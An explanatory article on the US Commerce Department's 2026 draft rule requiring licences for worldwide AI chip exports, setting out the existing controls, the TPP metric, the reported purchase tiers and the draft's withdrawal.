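# The US Commerce Department's draft rule on worldwide AI chip export licences and its withdrawal in March 2026

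## How did the United States control AI chip exports before March 2026?

On 26 February 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the White House a draft rule on AI chip exports. According to press reports of 5 March, it would have required a government licence for nearly every export of advanced AI chips, with stricter review for larger purchases, and the largest buyers would have been expected to invest in American AI. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it, and existing controls stayed in force.

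### Chips and clusters

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games. GPUs suit AI because a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions on big grids of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of these at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its H100 and H200 chips belong to the Hopper generation, and its GB300 products use a newer GPU, Blackwell Ultra.

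A single chip is of little use for training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Nvidia's technical description of Blackwell Ultra lists the older Hopper chips at about 2 petaFLOPS, or 2 × 10^15 operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one Hopper chip would take about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 arithmetic operations, a round figure for a very large training run. A hundred thousand chips would take about six days in theory, but a good deal longer in practice because real installations never reach the chips' top speed.

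Those hundred thousand chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Chips linked to work on one computing task form a cluster, and the links are a large part of what the buyer pays for. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, each exchanging data with the others at 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions. For traffic beyond the rack, Nvidia lists a network connection of 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second per GPU. A thousand chips scattered among a hundred buyers can run finished models well, but are poorly suited to training a new frontier model. A government worried about frontier AI may therefore care how many chips a single buyer gets, as well as which country they go to.

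The worry behind the controls is mainly military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by saying that advanced AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods with military uses. Its regulations list the controlled goods and the destinations for which each one requires permission. They apply to shipments from the United States, resale from one foreign country to another, and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

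Exporters can get permission through a licence or a licence exception. For a licence, the exporter applies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other government departments examine the buyer and the intended use. An approval can carry conditions. A licence exception is a standing permission, which BIS's *Part 740* defines as an authorisation to export, "under stated conditions", goods that would otherwise need a licence. An exporter who meets the conditions can ship without waiting for an individual decision, but the chip remains a controlled good, and an exporter who doesn't meet them still needs a licence. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in 2023, covers some powerful chips for uses outside data centres and some weaker data-centre chips.

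When an exporter needs a licence, the regulations also set the standard officials use to review the application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it by default, and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. In case-by-case review, officials have no default and decide based on the particular buyer, product and use.

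These starting positions affect how many companies apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected 100 more applications a year. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that companies are more likely to apply when they don't face a presumption of denial.

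### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a measure of computing power that manufacturers cannot easily design around, and its first attempt partly failed. The controls of October 2022 depended in part on how fast a chip communicates with other chips. Nvidia designed its products for China around that very limit, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit and built the controls around total processing performance (TPP):

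TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Data sheets already use this count, so TPP is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the input numbers.

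TPP includes the bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The main threshold for control is 4,800, but chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also be controlled if their performance is high enough relative to their area.

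Many chips work at several bit lengths, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses whichever gives the highest TPP. Exporters must use the chip's speed for "dense" calculations, not the higher "sparse" speed that makers often also advertise, which a chip reaches by skipping zeros.

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits, which Nvidia rounds to 2 petaFLOPS. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832.

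The name GB300 covers more than one thing. A GB300 "superchip" joins one general-purpose processor to two Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and 36 superchips make up the 72-GPU rack. Nvidia rates a single GPU at 15 petaFLOPS, or 15,000 trillion operations a second, of dense computing in NVFP4, its 4-bit number format. Multiplying 15,000 by the 4-bit length gives 60,000. Nvidia's figure for the whole rack, 1,080 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit computing, also works out to 15 per GPU.

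| Chip | Dense operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 |
| One GPU of the GB300 generation | 5,000 trillion | 8 | 40,000 |
| One GPU of the GB300 generation | 15,000 trillion | 4 | 60,000 |

The export rules therefore count each Blackwell Ultra GPU at its 4-bit TPP of 60,000, about 3.8 times that of an H100. At 8 bits the ratio is only 2.5. On many chips TPP is the same at both precisions, because halving the bit length doubles the speed, but Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. How much of that speed a buyer can use depends on whether 4-bit numbers are precise enough for the work, though Nvidia reports gains from the 4-bit format in both training and running models.

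### Which countries needed a licence

The controls of October 2022 targeted China and Macau. A year later BIS extended them to three of its country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), except for countries that also belonged to one of two groups of closer partners. BIS wanted to stop diversion, the movement of exported chips to a user or country not authorised to receive them. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a summary of the 2023 rule on the legal news site JD Supra, cites the United Arab Emirates as an example of a newly covered country. The extension also covered Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Vietnam and most of Central Asia.

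On 5 March 2026, exporters needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to around 40 countries. About 20 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, were under US arms embargoes, and licence applications for them faced a presumption of denial that amounted to a ban on the most advanced chips. For the other countries, the 2023 rule set a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or an embargoed country.

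Countries move between these categories. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia from the embargoed group, after the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country. Cambodia is still listed elsewhere in group D in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, so exporters still needed a licence but were no longer almost certain to be refused one. The August 2026 version of that list no longer includes the United Arab Emirates anywhere in group D.

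Everywhere else, exporters in practice needed no licence for most sales, although the regulations still required one. The Biden administration had introduced a worldwide licence requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The requirement was still in the government's online edition of its regulations in June 2026 (eCFR, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*). The Trump administration had not enforced it since May 2025 except, according to the law firm Covington (2026), for the three D groups and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in embargoed countries or Macau. Most American allies therefore received AI chips freely, as did Malaysia, India and Brazil, which are also outside group D.

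The control on companies applied even when they operated abroad. BIS introduced it in November 2023 and later confirmed that it was still enforcing it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to receive chips that a Malaysian-owned data centre could receive without one. But because the control concerned who received the chips, it generally did not stop the Malaysian-owned centre from renting computing time to a Chinese customer over the internet.

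### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Trump administration loosened the controls on China two months before the draft became public. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese customers, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the corresponding rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

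The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800, so it qualifies. A GPU of the GB300 generation, at 60,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits and stays under the presumption of denial. For qualifying chips, BIS reviews exports to China and Macau case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

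- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
- the computing power of that chip model shipped to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment before it leaves;
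- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the recipient screens its own customers to keep such users from gaining remote access;
- BIS has a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.

The 50 per cent cap is based on a model's total sales to American customers since its launch there. For every two H200s sold in the United States, including those sold before the rule existed, the cap allows one to be exported to China.

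Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made abroad must first enter the country. A presidential proclamation that took effect on the same day as the rule put a 25 per cent tariff on such imports, and Covington concludes that exporters would presumably pay it to bring the chips in for laboratory testing. It was unclear how many chips China would let in. Covington cites reports from January that the Chinese government had told several companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions.

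### White House review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change these controls quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments before they issue a rule, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from this requirement. BIS often issues interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. In 2023, it defended this practice by arguing that six months' notice of the October 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

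The main check on a draft rule before publication is review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. OIRA reviews draft rules that count as "significant" under a 1993 executive order, as the January rule did. It helps ensure that rules reflect the president's policies, according to both the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

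According to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), OIRA must circulate a significant draft within 10 days to other agencies, whose heads can object in writing. The review normally ends within 90 days but can be extended by 30. For a draft that arrived on 26 February 2026, the 90 days would have run until 27 May. During the review, the agency that wrote the rule may not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

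When an agency publishes a rule's final text, it sets the date from which the rule is enforceable, according to *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, an official guide. Before publication, other departments can press for changes, OIRA can return the draft, and the agency can withdraw it. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003), a study by Congress's audit office, examined cases of each. A draft under review is therefore not binding. A company that shipped 10,000 GPUs to a French-owned data centre in France on 6 March 2026 needed no licence, whatever the draft at the White House contained.

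## Where did the draft come from, and how is its content known?

The March draft grew out of a promise to replace the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, whose main requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. On 7 May, a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called that rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule", according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). BIS formally announced the rescission on 13 May, arguing in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the Biden rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

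The announcement used the word "rescission", but formally removing the rule would take another regulation. BIS planned to publish one and to issue a replacement rule "in the future", but gave no date for either. In the meantime, it published guidance on Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train and run Chinese AI models, and the tactics of companies that divert chips.

Nobody outside the government knew what would replace Biden's export rules, and officials may not have known either. Axios reported that the replacement could be a new rule or an executive order. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration aims to scrap Biden-era AI chip export rules*, one idea under discussion in May 2025 was a worldwide licensing system based on agreements between governments, which is close to what the press described ten months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank,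 recommended keeping Biden's country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and favoured using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets, and that lifting most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress about another approach, under which allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service that used it.

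### The plan for Malaysia and Thailand

The first draft to reach the press was much narrower than any of these ideas. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Commerce had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, because officials suspected that smugglers were moving chips through both countries to China. The report, which Free Malaysia Today also ran as *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said officials planned to issue the controls when they formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

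Chip shipments to Malaysia had surged in the preceding months. Prosecutors in neighbouring Singapore had charged three men with defrauding customers about the final destination of servers that may have contained advanced Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier that there was "no evidence" of diversion, though he wasn't speaking about any particular country.

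Under the plan, companies with headquarters in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping AI chips to the two countries without a licence for a few months after publication. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, since many chip companies use factories in Southeast Asia for packaging, the step in which a finished chip gets its protective case.

Bloomberg's sources did not regard this as a full replacement for the Biden rule. It left open what security conditions should apply to American chips in foreign data centres, a question that mattered most to the Gulf states. It was also unclear whether the administration would regulate shipments to more countries.

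BIS did not put the controls on Malaysia and Thailand into force, and the draft it sent to the White House in February 2026 covered nearly the whole world. The two-country rule would have dealt with two suspected smuggling routes, whereas worldwide licensing would also have given Washington a say over large data centres in countries where it suspected no smuggling. The November rule later returned to the narrower idea. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Thailand are two of the five countries that rule added.

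### The regulatory agenda

Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which appears twice a year. The spring 2025 edition had two entries on replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, both covered in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*.

The first was a new proposal called "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide". BIS wanted it to protect advanced chips and other core AI technology while encouraging innovation in the United States and among "trusted partners". The bureau classed it as a proposed rule, so the public would have been able to comment before it took effect. BIS was aiming for August 2025, which had already passed when the law firm Baker Botts wrote *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. The firm expected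 Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom to be among the partners, but this was its own forecast.

The second entry, "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was already at the final-rule stage, and the March draft seems to have come from it. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), a blog post on the draft's arrival at the White House, treats the draft as a continuation of the rulemaking that produced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the agenda summary it quotes, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of that rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for the use of American AI technology abroad.

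By the time Commerce wrote its plan for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the project had been renamed "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls" (RIN 0694-AJ90 in the government's register of rules). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* describes a single interim final rule that would formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and set up the new framework. With an interim final rule, companies and foreign governments would have lost the chance for early input that the "Secure Sharing" proposal offered. The plan does not mention that proposal, and BIS may have dropped it or merged it into the new rule.

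### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The new title referred to a 28-page plan that the White House released on 23 July 2025. The plan called for tighter enforcement against China and other adversaries, and for more exports of American AI to everyone else. On enforcement, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* lists these recommendations:

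- explore the use of location verification features in AI chips, to make sure that the chips are not in "countries of concern";
- check more often how buyers use their chips in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially where BIS has no export control officer;
- control the components of chipmaking machines as well as the complete machines;
- press allies to adopt matching controls and, if they sell China what American companies may not, respond with tariffs or with rules that extend American controls to foreign-made goods.

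To promote exports, Commerce was to collect proposals under the plan from groups of companies for "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications. Commerce and other agencies would then help arrange deals that met American security requirements. The packages were meant for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". According to the plan, countries unable to get American technology would turn to rivals.

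These recommendations do not include a worldwide licence requirement, but parts of the March draft do have a basis in the plan. The site visits that Reuters reported would have been a form of end-use monitoring, and security promises from foreign governments fit the idea of deals on American terms. However, the plan's extra monitoring was for high-risk countries, while the draft would have required licences even for close allies. The title is therefore weak evidence of how closely the draft followed the president's policy, and one White House official told Axios that the draft did not follow it.

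### The version sent to the White House

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) received the draft on 26 February 2026 under the shorter title "AI Action Plan Implementation". Most of what is known about its drafting comes from a source who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, the text had 129 pages and was BIS's sixth version. Axios adds that a draft needs Lutnick's signature to leave the department. Lutnick must therefore have agreed to send it, but this does not show support for every provision.

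The Office of Management and Budget, which includes OIRA, had until 12 March to return the results of the review by other agencies, according to the same source. That was two weeks after the draft arrived, though OIRA normally has up to 90 days.

Another administration official described the draft to Axios as a "very, very early set of ideas". That is hard to reconcile with the draft being a sixth version, 129 pages long, that had needed the secretary's signature. The official may have meant that other departments had not yet agreed to anything, which was true of any draft at that stage. The draft also seems long given the promise of a much simpler rule, but page count is a poor measure here because a rule usually comes with a long explanation and part of this one had to undo its predecessor.

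### The press reports as evidence

Bloomberg first reported the draft on 5 March. According to *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Commerce officials had written regulations that would require American approval for AI chip shipments anywhere in the world. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources and warned that the proposal could change substantially or be shelved.

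Reuters had stronger evidence because its reporters, Alper and Nellis, had seen a document. They took from it the figures that most discussion of the draft relies on, for purchases of up to 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. They could also report that the draft did not cover model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves), which the AI Diffusion Rule had restricted. An omission like this is difficult to establish from conversations alone, since a source may not have mentioned the subject.

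It is not certain what the document was. Alper and Nellis first called it "a document" and later "the draft", and gave no title, date or page count. It could have been the full text, an earlier version or a summary. Reuters later tied it to the rule under review when Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, gave the rule's title from OIRA's website and described its content from the document Reuters had seen.

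Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, summarised the coverage in *The United States is considering "globalizing" the approval system for AI chip* (2026). According to this summary, the Financial Times reported that for the largest purchases, the buyer's country would have to commit to investing in AI infrastructure in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the draft measured purchases in Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the same summary.

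These accounts agree on the outline but differ on an important condition for foreign governments. Reuters reported that officials were considering requiring investment *or* security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. In Wallstreetcn's summary, the buyer's country would have to provide both. Under the version Reuters reported, a government might have met the condition with security guarantees alone. The reporters' sources may have seen different versions of the draft, or one of the accounts may have simplified it.

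Reuters' account deserves more weight than Wallstreetcn's, which is based on other outlets' reports and has unreliable English wording. Wallstreetcn quotes Commerce as saying "We are not" about a return to the AI Diffusion Rule, but the department wrote "We will not". It also says in one place that the largest orders "may" require investment, and in another that they will.

Commerce responded on 5 March in a post on X. It said it would not return to the AI Diffusion Rule, as reports had suggested, and called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It then pointed to its agreements with Gulf states and said there were "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach".

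The Tom's Hardware headline *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* goes much further than the department's post. In the passages the press quoted, Commerce confirmed only that discussions were under way. It neither confirmed nor denied a worldwide licence requirement or any threshold, and its rejection of the AI Diffusion Rule did not rule out a different worldwide system. People familiar with the draft told Freifeld that it, too, seemed quite burdensome.

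### What remains uncertain

Government records show the draft's existence, title and dates. After the withdrawal, an administration official also acknowledged that the rule had been a draft and called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule's worldwide reach is nearly as certain, since Bloomberg and Reuters both reported it and Reuters had a document to check it against. The reported thresholds are probably right for at least one version of the draft. The conditions attached to them are less certain, because each outlet summarised them in its own words and a single "or" can change what a buyer would have been required to do.

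Some of the reported numbers are also ambiguous without the text. Alper and Nellis write of 200,000 "chips" without naming a model. If the draft counted chips, a buyer would have reached the top threshold at 200,000, whether they were H100s or GB300s. If it converted other chips into GB300 equivalents by TPP, at about 3.8 H100s to one GB300-generation GPU, a buyer could have acquired about 760,000 H100s before reaching that threshold.

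## How would the size of a purchase have decided the review?

The press reports agree that buyers would have faced closer review under the March draft as they acquired more chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites Bloomberg in giving two thresholds, 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Reuters reported both and a third, at 100,000. The two accounts differ on what a buyer of between 1,000 and 200,000 chips would have had to do and when its government would have had to take part.

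### Up to 1,000 chips

Bloomberg reported that purchases of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a relatively simple review, with exemptions for some buyers. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, and that an exemption would have depended on conditions about monitoring the chips and linking them together.

These descriptions are compatible. A licence would have been the default, and the exemption would probably have worked like one of BIS's existing licence exceptions. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets the exemption the same way. Under the draft rule, a French laboratory that could buy 500 chips freely on 5 March would have had to apply for a licence or meet the exemption's conditions.

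A buyer of this size would struggle to train a frontier model. At 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second each, 1,000 GB300-generation GPUs would need about 230 days to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice. Nvidia sells these GPUs in racks of 72, so a buyer could have bought thirteen racks, or 936 GPUs, and stayed within the limit. A fourteenth rack would have brought the total to 1,008 and moved the purchase into the next tier.

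### Preclearance and site visits

Organisations that wanted larger clusters would have needed preclearance before applying for an export licence, according to Capacity, a trade publication on data centres and telecoms. Capacity also reported that the conditions could have included detailed disclosure of the buyer's business model, visits to the data centre by US officials, or other criteria specific to the project.

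The question about business models makes sense because the existing controls generally did not stop data centres from renting computing time to Chinese customers. A drug company that uses its own chips poses less of this risk than a cloud company with thousands of customers, even if both order the same hardware. Critics of the draft at Fudan University predict that officials would also have asked who was leasing the computing power and even about the architecture of the AI models, which goes well beyond "business models".

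Fudan University compares preclearance to BIS's Validated End-User programme, under which the bureau vets a company in advance and then lets it receive certain goods without individual licences. Preclearance would also have involved advance vetting, but a precleared buyer would still have had to apply for a licence. It is not known whether one preclearance would have covered several orders or data centres. If it had, a steadily expanding cloud company would have had far less paperwork than if it had needed a new preclearance each time.

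Site visits have a precedent in BIS's end-use checks, in which officials verify who has the goods and how they are used. Fudan University suggests that in a data centre this could mean inspecting the servers and reading their operating logs. Counting the servers would show whether the chips were still there, but identifying remote users would require the logs or customer records.

American officials have no general right to enter a building in Norway or Malaysia. The owner could agree to visits as a condition of the licence, but the host government might object. Fudan University argues that such visits would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. Visits might therefore have involved host governments in middle-tier purchases, even if the draft gave them no formal role there.

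### Government-to-government assurances

Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that governments would have had a formal role well before the top tier. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have had to provide government-to-government assurances, which are security promises made to Washington by the government of the buyer's country. A firm would have had to persuade its government to make these promises or rely on promises the government had already made.

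The document seen by Reuters cited Saudi Arabia as a precedent because the Trump administration had already required such assurances from it. Company and government promises can overlap, as they did in the Saudi case. Humain, a state-backed AI company, gave American officials its own detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Saudi communications ministry and the national data and AI authority also took part in the talks, which covered how to store the chips, who could have which level of access, where to deploy them and what network to connect them to, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*.

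The Japan Times (2025) reported that, in return, the United States would look favourably on applications for a negotiated volume of chips under the planned accord. Exporters would still apply for licences, but the two governments would have settled the main questions beforehand. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for Humain and the Emirati company G42. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has urged the department to publish those requirements. Until it does, the Gulf deals are only a rough guide to what other governments would have had to promise.

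### More than 200,000 chips

According to TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the host government would have had to take part in approving the largest purchases, those that would leave a single company owning more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. The United States would have approved these exports only for allies that made strict security commitments and invested in American AI. Reuters reported that security guarantees alone might have been enough.

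Humain might have been one of the few buyers on this scale. In November 2025 it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia AI chips, according to a report on the website of the American radio station KFGO. That is three times the threshold and about 17 times what Commerce approved for the company the same day.

### Where Bloomberg and Reuters differ

| | Bloomberg's account | Reuters' account |
|---|---|---|
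| Unit | Nvidia GB300 GPUs | "Chips", no model given |
| Smallest buyers | Up to 1,000: simple review, possible exemptions | Under 1,000: possible licence, exemption on conditions |
| Middle range | Preclearance, then a licence application; possible disclosure of business model | Government-to-government assurances for firms wanting up to 100,000 |
| Site visits | Possible for clusters above 1,000 | Possible for installations of up to 200,000 |
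| Start of the top tier | More than 200,000 owned by one company in one country | Exports of 200,000 or more |
| First role for the buyer's government | Above 200,000 | At or below 100,000 |
| Conditions at the top | Security commitments and investment | Investment or security guarantees |

The most important disagreement is about when the buyer's government would have become involved. Both accounts could be right if they describe different kinds of involvement. A government might have given Washington general security assurances covering all its companies, but taken part in approving a specific project only if it exceeded 200,000 chips. The Saudi accord had a somewhat similar structure. The unspecified "other criteria" in Capacity's description of the middle tier might also have included government assurances, which Washington could then have asked for only in some cases.

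A third explanation is that the outlets' sources saw different versions of the draft, and BIS may have changed the role of foreign governments from one version to another. The first explanation seems the most natural, but the published reports don't confirm it.

Reuters' account also leaves unclear whether larger buyers would have had to give assurances. It mentions them for firms that want up to 100,000 chips but not for firms that want 150,000. It would be odd to ask less of the larger buyer, and Alper and Nellis write that installations of up to 200,000 chips could "also" require visits. This suggests that each tier kept the requirements of the one below, with visits added to assurances in the middle tier and further conditions added in the top tier.

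If so, the "or" in the top tier's condition is puzzling. A government could hardly have met the condition for 250,000 chips by repeating the assurances it had given for 60,000, because the top tier would then have added nothing. Either the top tier required stricter security guarantees, or investment was compulsory, as Bloomberg reported. Freifeld repeated the "or" in Reuters' report on the withdrawal, so it was probably not a slip, but both reports rely on the same document, so the second is not separate evidence.

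Readers would need the text of the draft rule to know whether investment was compulsory, whether a buyer of 60,000 chips needed its government's help, and whether site visits were required. Both accounts describe the visits only as possible.

### Three buyers

Suppose a research institute wants 800 GB300-generation GPUs, a cloud company wants 60,000 and a state-backed AI company wants 250,000, each for one country outside the United States. *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a page by the vendor ServerSimply, puts the power use of a 72-GPU rack at about 132 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU.

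A whole data centre needs more power per GPU, because it also runs cooling and other equipment. In October 2025 the British company Nscale (2025) announced sites with 104,000 GB300s in about 240 megawatts and 23,000 in 50 megawatts, or 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives 1.2 megawatts for a unit of eight racks of the preceding model, the GB200, or 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, which is between the other two estimates.

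| GPUs | Racks of 72 | Power for the racks | Power for the whole site | Time for 10^26 operations at full 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 12 | 1.5 MW | 1.8 MW | 290 days |
| 60,000 | 834 | 110–120 MW | 130–140 MW | 4 days |
| 250,000 | 3,473 | 460–490 MW | 540–580 MW | 22 hours |

KFGO's report valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at roughly $1 billion, though prices vary. At that price, the institute would spend about $23 million on chips, the cloud company $1.7 billion and the state-backed company $7 billion.

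The institute would have been in the lowest tier under both accounts. Its supplier would have had to go through a simple review to get a licence, unless the sale qualified for an exemption.

In Bloomberg's version, the cloud company would have sought preclearance, perhaps explained its business model and agreed to visits, and then its supplier could have applied for the licence. All of this would have depended mainly on the company's own conduct. In Reuters' version, the company would also have needed promises from its government. A well-run company in a country on poor terms with Washington could have failed for reasons outside its control, while a competitor in a neighbouring country could have relied on an agreement its government had already signed.

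The state-backed company would have needed its government's involvement under Bloomberg's account of the rule, and almost certainly under Reuters' as well. Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI were planning a project of this size, a 500-megawatt facility in Saudi Arabia, according to KFGO. At 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, it could power roughly 220,000 to 230,000 GB300s, enough to cross the top threshold if one company owned them all.

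The threshold of 200,000 chips makes more sense as the point at which a project became big enough for governments to negotiate over than as a purely technical limit. Fudan University describes a deployment on that scale as sufficient to train the most advanced models, but a buyer did not need that many chips to train a very large one. As the last column of the table shows, 60,000 GPUs could perform 10^26 operations in four days at full speed, or in a few weeks at a more realistic speed, and an order of that size would have been in the middle tier.

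### One company in one country

TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg compares the top threshold with Nscale's contract to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) puts the value of the contract at about $23 billion, which pays for computing services as well as chips. It gives a good sense of scale, but the contract itself would not have reached the top tier. Nscale's announcement divides the chips among four countries:

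| Site | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Texas, United States | 104,000 |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 |
| Loughton, United Kingdom | 23,000 |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 |

More than half of these chips were for Texas, and chips that stay in the United States are not exports. The other 87,600 were for Norway, Britain and Portugal, with far fewer than 200,000 going to each country. In Bloomberg's account, Nscale would have needed preclearance for all three sites, but no host government would have had to take part. In Reuters' account, all three governments might have had to give assurances.

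The top tier's threshold applied to one company in one country, which made it much looser than it may sound. A company could have owned 150,000 GB300s in each of three countries, or 450,000 in all, without reaching the top tier anywhere. Three unrelated companies could also have owned 450,000 between them in a single country without its government having any formal role, in Bloomberg's account of the draft. For most countries, the AI Diffusion Rule instead limited the national total, to around 50,000 H100-equivalents according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

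Counting chips by owner makes sense if the worry is large clusters, but the owner is not always the user. If Nscale owns chips that Microsoft rents, they count towards Nscale's total. A large customer could have rented 100,000 chips from each of three owners in one country, for a total of 300,000, while every owner stayed in the middle tier. Disclosure of business models might have alerted officials to this, but the reports do not mention a limit on how many chips one customer could rent.

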